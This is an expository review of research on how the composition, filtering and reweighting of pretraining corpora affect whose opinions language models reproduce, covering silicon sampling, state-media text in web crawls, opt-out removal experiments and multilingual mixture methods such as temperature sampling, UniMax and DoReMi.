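In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short backstories taken from real respondents to the American National Election Studies, and found that its answers to political questions were related to one another much as people's were. They argued that the bias of such a model is "fine-grained and demographically correlated", so the right prompt can bring out the views of many different groups. Researchers call the method silicon sampling.

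This seems to contradict the finding that models reflect only some Americans. The two results can be partly reconciled, because OpinionQA's main test measures a model's default answers, while a backstory changes the context, as the revealing prompt did in the earlier herder example. But Santurkar and colleagues also tried describing groups in the prompt, and da Silva and colleagues cite their results among the evidence that such descriptions do not significantly improve the match between a model's answers and a group's.

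In *Missing the Margins*, Sen, Lutz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 211 papers from before December 2024 on whether language models represent demographic groups. Of these papers, 29% concluded that the models do, 34% that they do in part and 32% that they do not. The rest reached no conclusion.

| Population the paper studied | Papers | Share concluding that models are representative |
|---|---|---|
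| Not defined | 75 | 45% |
| Outside the US | 39 | 23% |
| US, stated | 54 | 22% |
| US, implied by the categories | 34 | 14% |
| The whole world | 9 | 11% |

These shares imply that more than half of the roughly 61 favourable papers never defined the population they were about. Favourable papers were also more likely to give only an overall result, with no breakdown by group (30%, compared with 10% of unfavourable papers). Among papers that drew a favourable conclusion about race, 47% did not list the racial categories they used.

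The share of favourable papers in the review does not measure how well models reproduce public opinion, because only 23% of the papers simulated human behaviour, while 43% dealt with advice, such as whether a model treats job applicants fairly. Sen and colleagues also counted a paper as favourable if it successfully reduced a model's bias, which helps explain why 63% of papers that fine-tuned a model were favourable, but only 24% of those that used personas in prompts were.

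Wang tested what a backstory contributes by asking two small open models to answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey in the role of real respondents from 30 countries. With only age and sex in the prompt, the simulated country averages had a median correlation of −0.03 with the real ones. Adding the country's name raised the median correlation to 0.52, and further details about the person brought no consistent gain.

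Within a country, the simulated answers barely correlated with those of the individuals they were meant to imitate: the median correlation was at most 0.03, compared with 0.21 for a simple statistical model with five demographic variables. Estimating each country's average from its neighbours' averages, without a language model, ranked the countries about as well as a model given the country name did, and came much closer to the actual averages. The models seem to encode an expectation about each country that hardly varies with the person described.

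Such expectations can be stereotypes. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models and found that up to 10.5% of self-descriptions by simulated Hispanic people were not in English, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial group.

### Matching answers without matching people

A simulation can get the total for every survey answer right and still contain no realistic person. For example, half the people in a village might want both a new road and a new school, while the other half want neither. A simulation in which half want only the road and half want only the school gives the correct 50% for each, but none of its villagers has the same pair of views as a real one.

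Kumagae and Kaneko measured this kind of error in October 2026. They used 100 questions each from the World Values Survey's American sample and the American National Election Studies, and had six language models answer as people with given traits. For each real respondent, they found the most similar simulated one and measured the distance between their full sets of answers. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, which only the worst-matched 5% of people exceed, and divided it by the same figure for real people compared with one another:

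$$\text{respondent coverage gap}=\frac{d^{95}_{\text{real}\to\text{simulated}}}{d^{95}_{\text{real}\to\text{real}}}$$

A second sample of real people would score about 1. "Coverage" here means how well simulated respondents cover real ones, so the score does not directly measure what a corpus omits.

| Source of the simulated respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
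| Statistical model of answers and their correlations | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same six after calibration | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

Calibration adjusts the simulated answers to each question until their totals match those of the real group. This removed between 29% and 50% of each model's excess over 1. The rest remained because matching one question at a time does not correct how each simulated person's answers relate to one another. Weighting a sample to known population totals has a similar limit.

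The statistical models had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted and tested them on the same real respondents. But the calibration also used real answer totals for every group, which a researcher simulating an unknown population would not have. Larger models, more reasoning and a full record of earlier answers helped only a little. They sometimes brought the gap close to, or slightly below, that of separately drawn answers, but never as low as that of the statistical model with correlations.

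The language models failed in two ways. Llama 3.3 70B produced simulated respondents who clustered around typical combinations of answers, which left unusual real respondents without a close match. On the Election Studies, GPT-5.4 nano produced combinations unlike those of any real respondent. An auditor could easily mistake either error for evidence that a group is absent from the training data, when the fault is in the simulation.

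### Other causes of a skewed answer

Prompt format alone can reverse a result. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, Wang's simulated country averages correlated at −0.82 with the real ones, so the models tended to rank tolerant countries as intolerant. An auditor might conclude from this that the corpus contained almost nothing about attitudes in those countries.

The main cause was the answer scale. The prompt gave only a range of numbers, and on this question low numbers meant agreement. Of the 11 questions on which the models ranked countries backwards, 10 had a scale that ran in the opposite direction to the question. Wang then named the two ends of the scale in words, which left the models' knowledge of the countries unchanged, and the country name improved the ranking on eight of ten such questions instead of making it worse.

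A model may also be able to describe how opinion divides but fail to reproduce the division. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it returned 42 in 78% of calls. They then gave it personas and questions from OpinionQA, repeating each combination 50 times. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations.

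If 60% of a group holds a view, a model that always gives the group's most common answer will give that view 100% of the time. The views of the other 40% will be missing from its answers, even if the corpus contains plenty of their writing.

Jang and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model to estimate American opinion on 100 questions. When they collected answers from 100 simulated personas, the average error was 0.46, meaning that 46% of the answers would have to change to match the survey. When they asked the model to describe the distribution in a single reply, the error was 0.22. A question's error under one method was almost unrelated to its error under the other, so a poor simulated sample is weak evidence of what the model has learned. Shuffling the answer options and rephrasing the questions reduced the personas' error to 0.36, although these changes gave the model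 no new knowledge.

This collapse onto one answer grows during post-training. When Jang and colleagues asked versions of OLMo 2 to give answers in stated proportions, the error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example conversations, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after final reinforcement learning. Additional pretraining, which they tested on a different model, had no such effect. Comparing a finished assistant's answers with a survey therefore mixes the effects of its corpus with the effects of every later training stage.

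Post-training can also change which side a model's answers favor. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, selected OpinionQA questions on which most members of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They built 11 sets of training examples, raising the share of one group's answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and used them to train three base models by several common methods.

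On questions that the examples covered, the models generally amplified the imbalance. If 70% of the examples gave the Democrats' answer, a trained model would typically give the Democrats' answer on more than 70% of questions. A sizeable minority can therefore lose much of its influence even though its answers remain in the data. The amplification was weaker when the models reasoned before answering.

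Further training on a balanced set of example answers removed an existing preference and restored equal agreement with both groups. Direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, left the preference almost unchanged when given a balanced set. Whether balanced data corrects a skewed model therefore depends on the training method and on what the model learned before.

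But post-training does not fully explain the political lean. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant, and that the model's correlation with its training data rose only slightly after post-training, from 0.91 to 0.96. Pretraining text remains a plausible source of the lean, and the post-training data, which was even more one-sided, may have strengthened it.

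Comparing models can also test whether missing web text is the main cause of skewed answers. If it were, models trained on similar text should misrepresent the same groups. Da Silva and colleagues cite earlier work on "machine bias" in which the misrepresented groups varied by model and topic. A group that almost every model misrepresents, including base models given carefully labelled answer scales, would be a stronger candidate for undercoverage.

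A model's accurate answer about a group's views does not prove that the group's own writing is in the corpus, since the model may have learned from published survey reports. If nobody has surveyed a group, there are no such reports and no benchmark for checking the model's description.

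## Experiments that add or remove sources before training

A correlation between a corpus and a model cannot show that the text causes the model's lean, so some researchers change the corpus and train again. Fan and colleagues removed websites that had opted out of AI training, and average test scores barely changed. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a model extra training on news scripted by the Chinese state, and the model's answers became more favourable to China's government.

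### Changing the data and nothing else

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe a general method for such experiments. Researchers pick test questions, find the training documents that they suspect of influencing the answers, edit those documents, and repeat that stretch of training from a saved copy of the model. If $F$ is the score on the questions, the effect of the edit is

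$$F(\text{retrained model}) - F(\text{original model})$$

The two models' training differs only in the edited text, so if they behave differently, that text is one cause of the behaviour, though there may be others. In one test, Nadkarni and colleagues swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mention certain professions, to see whether this would weaken a model's gender stereotypes. Across their three case studies, the documents identified with existing methods did not fully explain the models' knowledge or biases. A small effect can therefore mean that the researchers edited the wrong documents.

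Researchers who remove a whole website don't have to search for relevant documents. But if the models trained with and without it must see the same number of tokens, other text has to replace the website, so the experiment compares the website with its replacement.

Retraining the largest models is too expensive, so researchers use small ones. If a small model's answers change, the text can have an effect at that size, but if they stay the same, the model may have been too small to learn the material. Removing a source could affect larger models more, because they memorise more of their training text, or less, because they are better at working out a missing fact from other text.

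### Training without the sites that opted out

Fan and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu, the English corpus that loses 8% of its tokens when a builder removes every site that blocks AI crawlers. They trained three models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and on 100 billion tokens. The first model's corpus included every site, and the second's included only sites that permit crawling. For the third, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which cut the permitted text by about another 4%. They use the term "data compliance gap" for the difference in performance between a model trained on all sites and one trained only on permitted sites.

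| Training text | Average of ten tests | WinoGrande | Questions about *New York Times* articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 42.5% | 52.2% | 28.9% |
| Permitted sites only | 42.8% | 57.5% | 27.5% |
| Permitted sites without listed news publishers | 42.6% | 55.2% | 27.3% |

The model trained on permitted sites leads on average only because of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test with two options per question. Without that test, the model trained on all sites would lead by 0.3 points. The average gap is close to zero in both cases.

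Some tests were too hard to reveal much about models of this size. On a common-sense test with five options per question, all three models scored between 20% and 21%, about what guessing would give. The *Times* questions have four options, and the models scored only a few points above the 25% expected from guessing, whereas GPT-4o answered 90% correctly. Fan and colleagues read the drop from 28.9% to 27.5% as a loss of specific knowledge, but with 1,000 questions, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about two points, which is larger than the drop.

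Losses were clearer on a separate set of factual questions, where the permitted-sites model did worse on facts from tables and lists and on false claims written to mislead language models. Removing the news publishers as well did not lower scores on political claims or on facts that change over time, where news should help most.

To test the effect of medical sites, Fan and colleagues took a model trained on permitted sites and varied only the last part of its training. One copy continued on permitted text, while another also got text from opted-out medical sites such as WebMD and BioMed Central. After 1.7 trillion tokens in total, the medical text raised the score on biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on public health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding opted-out news or science sites instead changed these scores by at most 1.1 points. In a shorter run of 100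 billion tokens, the medical text lowered the biomedical research score by 0.4 points and raised the health and science claims score by 0.6.

Leaving out medical publishers therefore seems to deprive a model of some knowledge, but the evidence comes from a few runs. The comparison with news is also uneven, because the medical sites held about 10 billion tokens and the news sites about 1 billion. Fan and colleagues mixed each group in at its natural share, so the last 100 billion tokens of training would have included roughly 200 million from the medical sites and 20 million from the news sites, which gave the news much less chance to affect the model.

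### Why removing news changed so little

Fan and colleagues suggest that many smaller publishers and republished articles, such as surviving copies of *New York Times* passages, made up for the missing news. The share of documents with a passage matching Medical Xpress, a health news site, fell by only 9%, because the site republishes much of its material from elsewhere. For example, a health education site also carried a Stanford press release about a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome. Matches with Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, fell by 35%, and many of the remaining matches were quotations from other sources, including lines from Poe's "The Raven".

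These counts make the explanation plausible but do not test it. A direct test would be to remove the reprints too, retrain and check whether scores fall. The counts also cover only three sites, none of them a research publisher. If journal articles have fewer substitutes than news, that could explain the gap in medicine, but someone would have to measure whether they do.

A more serious objection is that these benchmarks test facts and reasoning, not viewpoints. Suppose ten outlets report that a factory is closing. A corpus that loses nine of them still has the date and the number of jobs. But if the remaining outlet interviewed only the owner, the corpus has lost what the workers said, and none of the ten benchmarks would detect it. Fan and colleagues' results show that a builder can respect opt-outs with little loss of general knowledge, but they don't show whether doing so changes the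 opinions a model expresses. Asking the same three models survey questions would be an easy first check.

### Chinese state media in a web corpus

Waight and colleagues did measure opinions, in a paper published in *Nature* in May 2026. They conducted six studies of how government control of the media affects language models, five of them about China. They used two collections of "state-coordinated media", which they define as news that the state scripts or curates. One has 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had linked to government scripts. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

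In the first study, they searched for this text in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl. They compared documents by the five-word sequences they contain:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the number of times sequence $k$ occurs in each document. If two documents have 100 different sequences each and share 20 of them, their similarity is 0.2, which was the cut-off for a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above the cut-off. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other 95%.

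Over 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword. Most matching documents share passages with state-coordinated articles rather than reprinting them in full, often because a page combines several items or uses standard official phrases.

Waight and colleagues report that these matches are about 41 times as common as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio includes state text copied anywhere on the web, but Wikipedia text only from Wikipedia's own site. A fairer comparison is the ratio of 12 they found when they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way.

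In survey terms, the copying is a form of overcoverage. The two collections hold about 620,000 articles after deduplication, so CulturaX has roughly five matching documents for each. CulturaX's builders had already removed duplicates, but a page that repeats a scripted passage among other text doesn't count as one. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, so blocking those domains would miss most of the matches.

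Copied text makes up a larger share of the pages on a topic when the language has few independent pages about it. Suppose 1,000 independent pages in some language discuss its country's parliament, and 300 more carry copies of the government's account. Those copies make up 23% of the pages. If English has 100,000 independent pages on the same parliament, 300 translated copies would make up 0.3%. Waight and colleagues add that state outlets often have no paywall, partly because they do not face the financial pressures that independent newspapers do.

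### Adding scripted news to a model

Only the third study changes the training text. Waight and colleagues started with Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which had been trained on very little Chinese text. They trained separate copies on up to 64,000 additional documents of one kind: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or general Chinese web text that included neither kind of news. They then trained every copy on the same English instructions and asked it 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's.

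After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favourable answers to Chinese prompts almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state-controlled news and then general web text. Because all three made the answers more favourable, some of the shift comes from Chinese text in general. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on general web text answered yes. The model trained on other state-controlled news called the system a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

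The effect was strongest in Chinese. It spread mainly to Japanese and, less so, to Korean, which both share some written characters with Chinese. English answers also shifted. This suggests that text in one language influences answers in that language most.

This experiment probably overstates the effect the same documents would have in ordinary pretraining. Text that comes last in training tends to have more influence, and the scripted news came after nearly everything else. Waight and colleagues also updated the model through a small set of added weights to save computing power. The results held when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they present the work as evidence of a plausible mechanism, not as a reproduction of how companies train their models.

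### The same questions in two languages

Outside researchers cannot retrain commercial models, so the other studies test these models for signs of the same influence. In the second, Waight and colleagues gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. They had probably trained on such text, although the test cannot show how much.

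In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. They translated each pair of answers into a single language so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each prompt had been in. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions about other subjects, they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

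When language models judged the answers, GPT-3.5's answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons, and GPT-4o's in 84.0%. For Anthropic's models, the figures were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The effect was no weaker in the more capable models, which is some evidence that the Llama 2 result was not a quirk of small models. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real users had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

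The sixth study covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. Waight and colleagues compared models' answers in that language with their answers in English. In countries with little press freedom, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language. In countries with the most press freedom, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly less favourable in the national language. The study used older models, but the researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5 for Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026).

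These comparisons have other possible explanations. People who write in Chinese may sincerely view their government more favourably than people who write about it in English. Companies may post-train their models differently in each language. A government that controls the press removes critical articles as well as publishing favourable ones, so undercoverage of critics could produce the same answers as overcoverage of official text. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study is decisive, but argue that state influence on training data best explains the six studies together. The retraining experiment is the strongest evidence for that argument because it compares scripted news with other Chinese text.

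### State media across languages

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counts state media pages in FineWeb and FineWeb-2. Its definition of state media includes both government-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT, and public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC. Among English state media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

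State media of all kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period. Multiplying the figures shows that controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% to 0.18% of English pages, while independent ones fell from 0.22% to 0.01%. The controlled share of state media therefore rose mainly because independent broadcasters almost disappeared from the crawl. Li and colleagues attribute the last sharp change, in 2024, to publishers opting out. These figures are based on 2025 labels for every year. With 2022 labels, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82% over the period.

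State media matters much more in some smaller languages.

| Language | Pages from all state media | Pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |

A high share can mean different things. In Māori, it comes from independent public broadcasters, without which the language would have even less text. The controlled outlets can also belong to a government outside the place where people speak the language. In 2025, they included the American agency that funds Radio Free Asia.

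State media sites supply only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, while 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX match state-coordinated text. The corpora and definitions differ, but counting by web address also misses state media articles that other sites have copied.

Some propaganda networks publish mainly on sites that hide their origin. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, searched Common Crawl for the Pravda network, a set of pro-Kremlin websites. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab says this will "almost certainly" skew future models, but that goes beyond its evidence because the model it tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, predates most of the Pravda pages.

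DFRLab's other tests gave mixed results. Llama reproduced an RT article about American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word, and Common Crawl had captured that article at least 17 times in 2023. Llama did not reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. A Chinese network called Glassbridge built many of its pages with JavaScript, so Common Crawl saved them without their text. A page's presence in a crawl is therefore weak evidence that it influenced a model, although a model can learn a claim without memorising the article.

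*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of a model's pretraining data, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses opposing views and leaves the web one-sided on certain topics. Filtering reduces the overrepresentation of official text, but it cannot supply articles that people were afraid to publish.

### Comparing removal with addition

Fan and colleagues found little change after removing text that had many substitutes, while Waight and colleagues found a large change after adding text to a model with limited Chinese ability. The two results fit the idea that a source matters most when it has few alternatives, but the experiments differ in several other ways.

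| | Removing opted-out sites | Adding scripted news |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English | Chinese |
| Model | 1.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch | 13 billion parameters, already trained |
| Position in training | Throughout | At the end |
| Outcome | Mostly facts and reasoning | Favourability to a government |

Any of these differences could account for part of the contrast. A better test would train models from scratch on Chinese text with and without the state-coordinated passages, then ask them both the factual and the political questions. If the effect of removing the passages depends on whether other text can substitute for them, political answers should change more than factual ones, and they should change less when the corpus contains plenty of independent Chinese journalism.

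Adding text from a region can teach a model more of the language without teaching it much more about the people who speak it. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) tested global models that developers had fine-tuned for Indian languages. The fine-tuning did not reliably improve the models' knowledge of Indian customs and sometimes reduced their general cultural knowledge. Pretraining on such text from the start might work better.

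Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal, repeats the same wording, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. Ordinary speakers of such a language rarely repeat each other's wording, so ten thousand pages of their varied opinions may shift a model less than ten thousand scripted articles would.

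## Reweighting and filtering the text already collected

After the crawl, builders can still change how much influence each page has. They can sample some text at a higher rate than its share of the corpus, much as a pollster gives extra weight to a group with too few respondents. Builders routinely do this for languages and for sources such as Wikipedia or computer code, and they also adjust the filters that determine which pages stay. They usually aim to raise test scores, and a mixture that does so doesn't necessarily represent people any better.

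### Temperature sampling

In mC4, Google's multilingual counterpart to C4, English had about 9.7 trillion characters, over 92,000 times as many as Yoruba, according to Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023) in *UniMax*. Tens of millions of people speak Yoruba, but a model trained on the languages in proportion to their text would hardly ever see it. Temperature sampling narrows such gaps by raising each language's share $p_l$ to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and rescaling:

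$$q_l=\frac{p_l^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha=1$ the shares stay as they are, and with $\alpha=0$ every language gets the same share. Many papers give the temperature $\tau=1/\alpha$ instead.

Suppose a corpus has 99 billion tokens in a large language and 1 billion in a small one. With $\alpha=0.3$, the sampling ratio falls from 99 to 1 to $99^{0.3}$ to 1, or about 4 to 1.

| $\alpha$ | Small language's share of training | Times the model sees each of its texts |
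|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3.9% | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 9.1 |
| 0.3 | 20.1% | 20 |
| 0 | 50% | 50 |

Among early multilingual models, Google's mBERT used a value of 0.7, while Google's mT5 and Facebook's XLM-R used 0.3. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still uses 0.3, for mixtures of up to 200 languages.

A survey weight comes from a census, whereas $\alpha$ usually comes from trial and error or from an earlier model. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of Southeast Asian languages, lowered English from 94.3% to 89.7% of the mixture to match its share in the data for Meta's Llama 2. Chung and colleagues compared each language's share of mT5's training data with its share of the world's native speakers. Even with $\alpha=0.3$, the training share ranged from a seventh of the speaker share to more than 900 times it. Chinese, Punjabi, Yoruba, Bengali and Hindi had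 the lowest training shares relative to their speaker shares.

### UniMax and its cap on repetition

Temperature sampling can repeat text too often in languages with little data. With mT5's settings and a trillion training tokens, training passed over the text of the rarest languages in mC4 more than 100 times. Chung and colleagues' alternative, UniMax, divides the training budget among languages as evenly as possible but never uses a language's text more than $N$ times.

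UniMax starts with the smallest language. If an equal share of the remaining budget would exceed $N$ passes through its text, the language gets $N$ passes and the rest goes to the others. With a budget of 100 billion tokens, a cap of four passes, and three languages with 1, 20 and 500 billion tokens, an equal share would be 33 billion, so the smallest language gets its maximum of 4 billion. The other two split the remaining 96 billion equally. Sampling in proportion to text would have given the three languages 0.2%, 4% and 96% of training, while UniMax gives them 4%, 48% and 48%.

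Chung and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on 107 language varieties and tested them on questions that native speakers wrote in nine languages. At the largest size, UniMax with no repetition averaged 84.4, compared with 84.0 for $\alpha=0.3$ and 82.2 for proportional sampling. Bengali rose from 83.8 under proportional sampling to 89.5. Much of the English text was evidently unnecessary for these tasks, since English fell by only one point when its share of training dropped from almost half to under 2%.

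UniMax aims to give each language an equal share of training, regardless of how many people speak it. In its trillion-token mixture, Slovenian gets 1.00% of training and Bengali 0.72% because the corpus has more Slovenian text, although Bengali has about a hundred times as many native speakers. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that language may be the wrong unit and suggest exploring mixtures that count each speaker equally. Such a mixture would immediately reach UniMax's limit on repeating text, since several of the languages with the most speakers per page have too little text to fill their share.

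### How repeated text loses its value

A model learns less from a text it has already seen. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that repeating a whole corpus up to about four times is nearly as good as having new text, and many builders adopted four as a limit. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied the more common case in which only the scarce part of a mixture repeats. In more than 2,000 training runs, the best number of passes through the scarce text rose with the training budget and reached 15 to 20. They attribute the difference to the fresh text in the rest of the mixture, which keeps the model from fitting too closely to the repeated part.

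They describe the falling value of repetition with a formula from Muennighoff and colleagues. If a language has $D$ unique tokens and the model goes through them $r$ times, they are worth

$$D_{\text{eff}}=D\left[1+r_1\left(1-e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right]$$

unique tokens, where $r_1$ is a constant estimated from training runs. If $r_1$ were 15, five passes would be worth 4.5 times the original text, 20 passes 11.8 times and 100 passes 16 times, which is the ceiling. In practice too much repetition does active harm. Past a certain number of passes, the model's predictions of new text in the scarce language got worse, because it had begun to memorise.

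Larger models reached this point sooner, although they performed better before it. With 50 million German tokens to mix with English, the best German share was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million. The largest model in the study had 805 million parameters, so the limits for today's leading models may be quite different.

Loosening a filter can work better than repeating the text that passes a strict one. Sedova and colleagues ranked English pages with the quality classifier from DCLM and treated high-scoring pages as the scarce text. After 30 billion training tokens, a model given pages from the 90th to the 99th percentile had a loss of 2.33 on the classifier's reference text, compared with 2.80 for a model that repeated the top 1%. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Loosening a filter for this reason would also bring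 back text from some of the trades and dialects that strict cut-offs remove.

The language runs measured how well the model predicted held-out pages from the same web corpus, so a lower loss shows only that the model has learned more from the people who write such pages.

### The cost to other languages

When one language's share of a fixed budget grows, the others shrink. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports that the developers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model tried both temperature sampling and UniMax. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.7 to 0.3 improved perplexity, a measure derived from loss, from 3.55 to 3.22 on their low-resource language but worsened it from 7.47 to 8.42 on one high-resource language. The developers went back to the original proportions because they cared more about the large languages. They present this choice of target population as a technical decision.

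In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) tested how real the conflict is. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, always 40% English, and varied the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages kept their natural proportions, adding more of them hardly affected English or the languages already included. Under temperature sampling with $\alpha$ at about 0.3, adding languages raised the loss on those already included by up to 0.1. They attribute this to the low quality of text in the rarest languages, which temperature sampling repeats most. Much of that text may be mislabelled or machine-translated, in which case giving the language a larger share does little for its speakers.

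With 25 other languages, English test scores were also lower under temperature sampling (43%) than under natural proportions (50%). The suggested reason is that temperature sampling cuts German and French text, which helps with English. That does not easily explain the full seven-point gap, because the two models predicted English text almost equally well.

In a separate experiment with 30 languages, Foroutan and colleagues kept 90 billion non-English tokens fixed and added English on top. Predictions in the other languages hardly got worse, even when English reached 60% of the total. The amount of text in a language seems to matter more than its percentage, and they advise builders to find and clean text in small languages before adjusting the balance between languages.

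### Mixtures set with the help of small models

Builders also have to decide how much to take from each source. The Pile's creators set its proportions by judgement. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, replaced judgement with a procedure that uses two small models. They train a reference model on the original mixture, then train a second model while adjusting the weights of the sources as it learns. At each step they compute a source's excess loss $\lambda_i$, the amount by which the second model predicts that source worse than the reference model does, and update its weight $w_i$:

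$$w_i^{\text{new}}=\frac{w_i\,e^{\lambda_i}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{\lambda_k}}$$

If two sources start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.5 and 0.1, one update changes the weights to about 60% and 40%. A small correction keeps any weight from reaching zero. The large model then trains on a mixture set by the average of the weights over the whole run.

With small models of 280 million parameters, this method raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model on five question-answering tests by 6.5 points. The large model needed 2.6 times fewer training steps to match the accuracy it reached with the original mixture. The weight of Pile-CC, the web portion of the Pile, rose from 11% to 61%, while scientific papers from one large preprint server fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. When Xie and colleagues used small models of a billion parameters, most of the added weight went to pages linked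 from Reddit. Two runs of the same method can give more weight to very different groups of writers because excess loss measures how much a model still has to learn from a source, not whom the source represents.

Newer methods usually train many small models on different mixtures, fit a statistical model that predicts test scores from the proportions, and choose the mixture with the best predicted scores. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) developed such a method for OLMo 3 and compared the choices involved. Earlier methods differed on almost all of these choices, and none of the six compared limited how often text could be repeated, so *Olmix* added a limit. As the set of sources changed during development, *Olmix* kept most of the earlier proportions and recalculated the rest, which improved average performance by about 12% over natural proportions.

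Performance here means 52 tasks in mathematics, coding and question answering. OLMo 3 is also the model whose political lean Ceron and colleagues compared with its training text. A builder could add survey questions to the 52 tasks and use the same statistical methods to see which mixtures brought a model's answers closer to the public's.

### Weights on single documents

Languages and sources are coarse units for reweighting. *SampleMix* (2025) instead gives each document its own sampling weight, based on its quality and how much it adds to the variety of the corpus. This method had the highest average accuracy of those tested, 47.8% over eight tasks, and needed 1.4 to 2.1 times fewer training steps to match the others. But it measures variety among texts rather than among the people who wrote them, so ten articles by one journalist on ten subjects would count as more varied than ten farmers'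 complaints about the same drought.

Importance sampling comes closer to survey weighting. It gives a document $x$ the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{corpus}}(x)}$$

so that the reweighted corpus resembles a chosen target. If a kind of text makes up 6% of the target and 2% of the corpus, it gets a weight of 3. The formula fails, as survey weights do, when the corpus has none of it.

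*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* compares importance sampling with a quality classifier that uses the same reference text. Importance sampling produced models that predicted the reference text better, but the classifier's selection led to better exam results, in some cases better than training on the reference text itself. A builder guided by test scores would therefore probably reject importance sampling. But a builder who wants a corpus to resemble a population needs it, along with a sample of that population's text as the target.

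### Why weights can fade during training

Builders can apply a weight by sampling a text more often or by multiplying its contribution to the loss. Statisticians have long relied on both methods, but in neural networks the effect of the weights can fade during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After enough passes through the data, networks with very different weights gave nearly the same answers.

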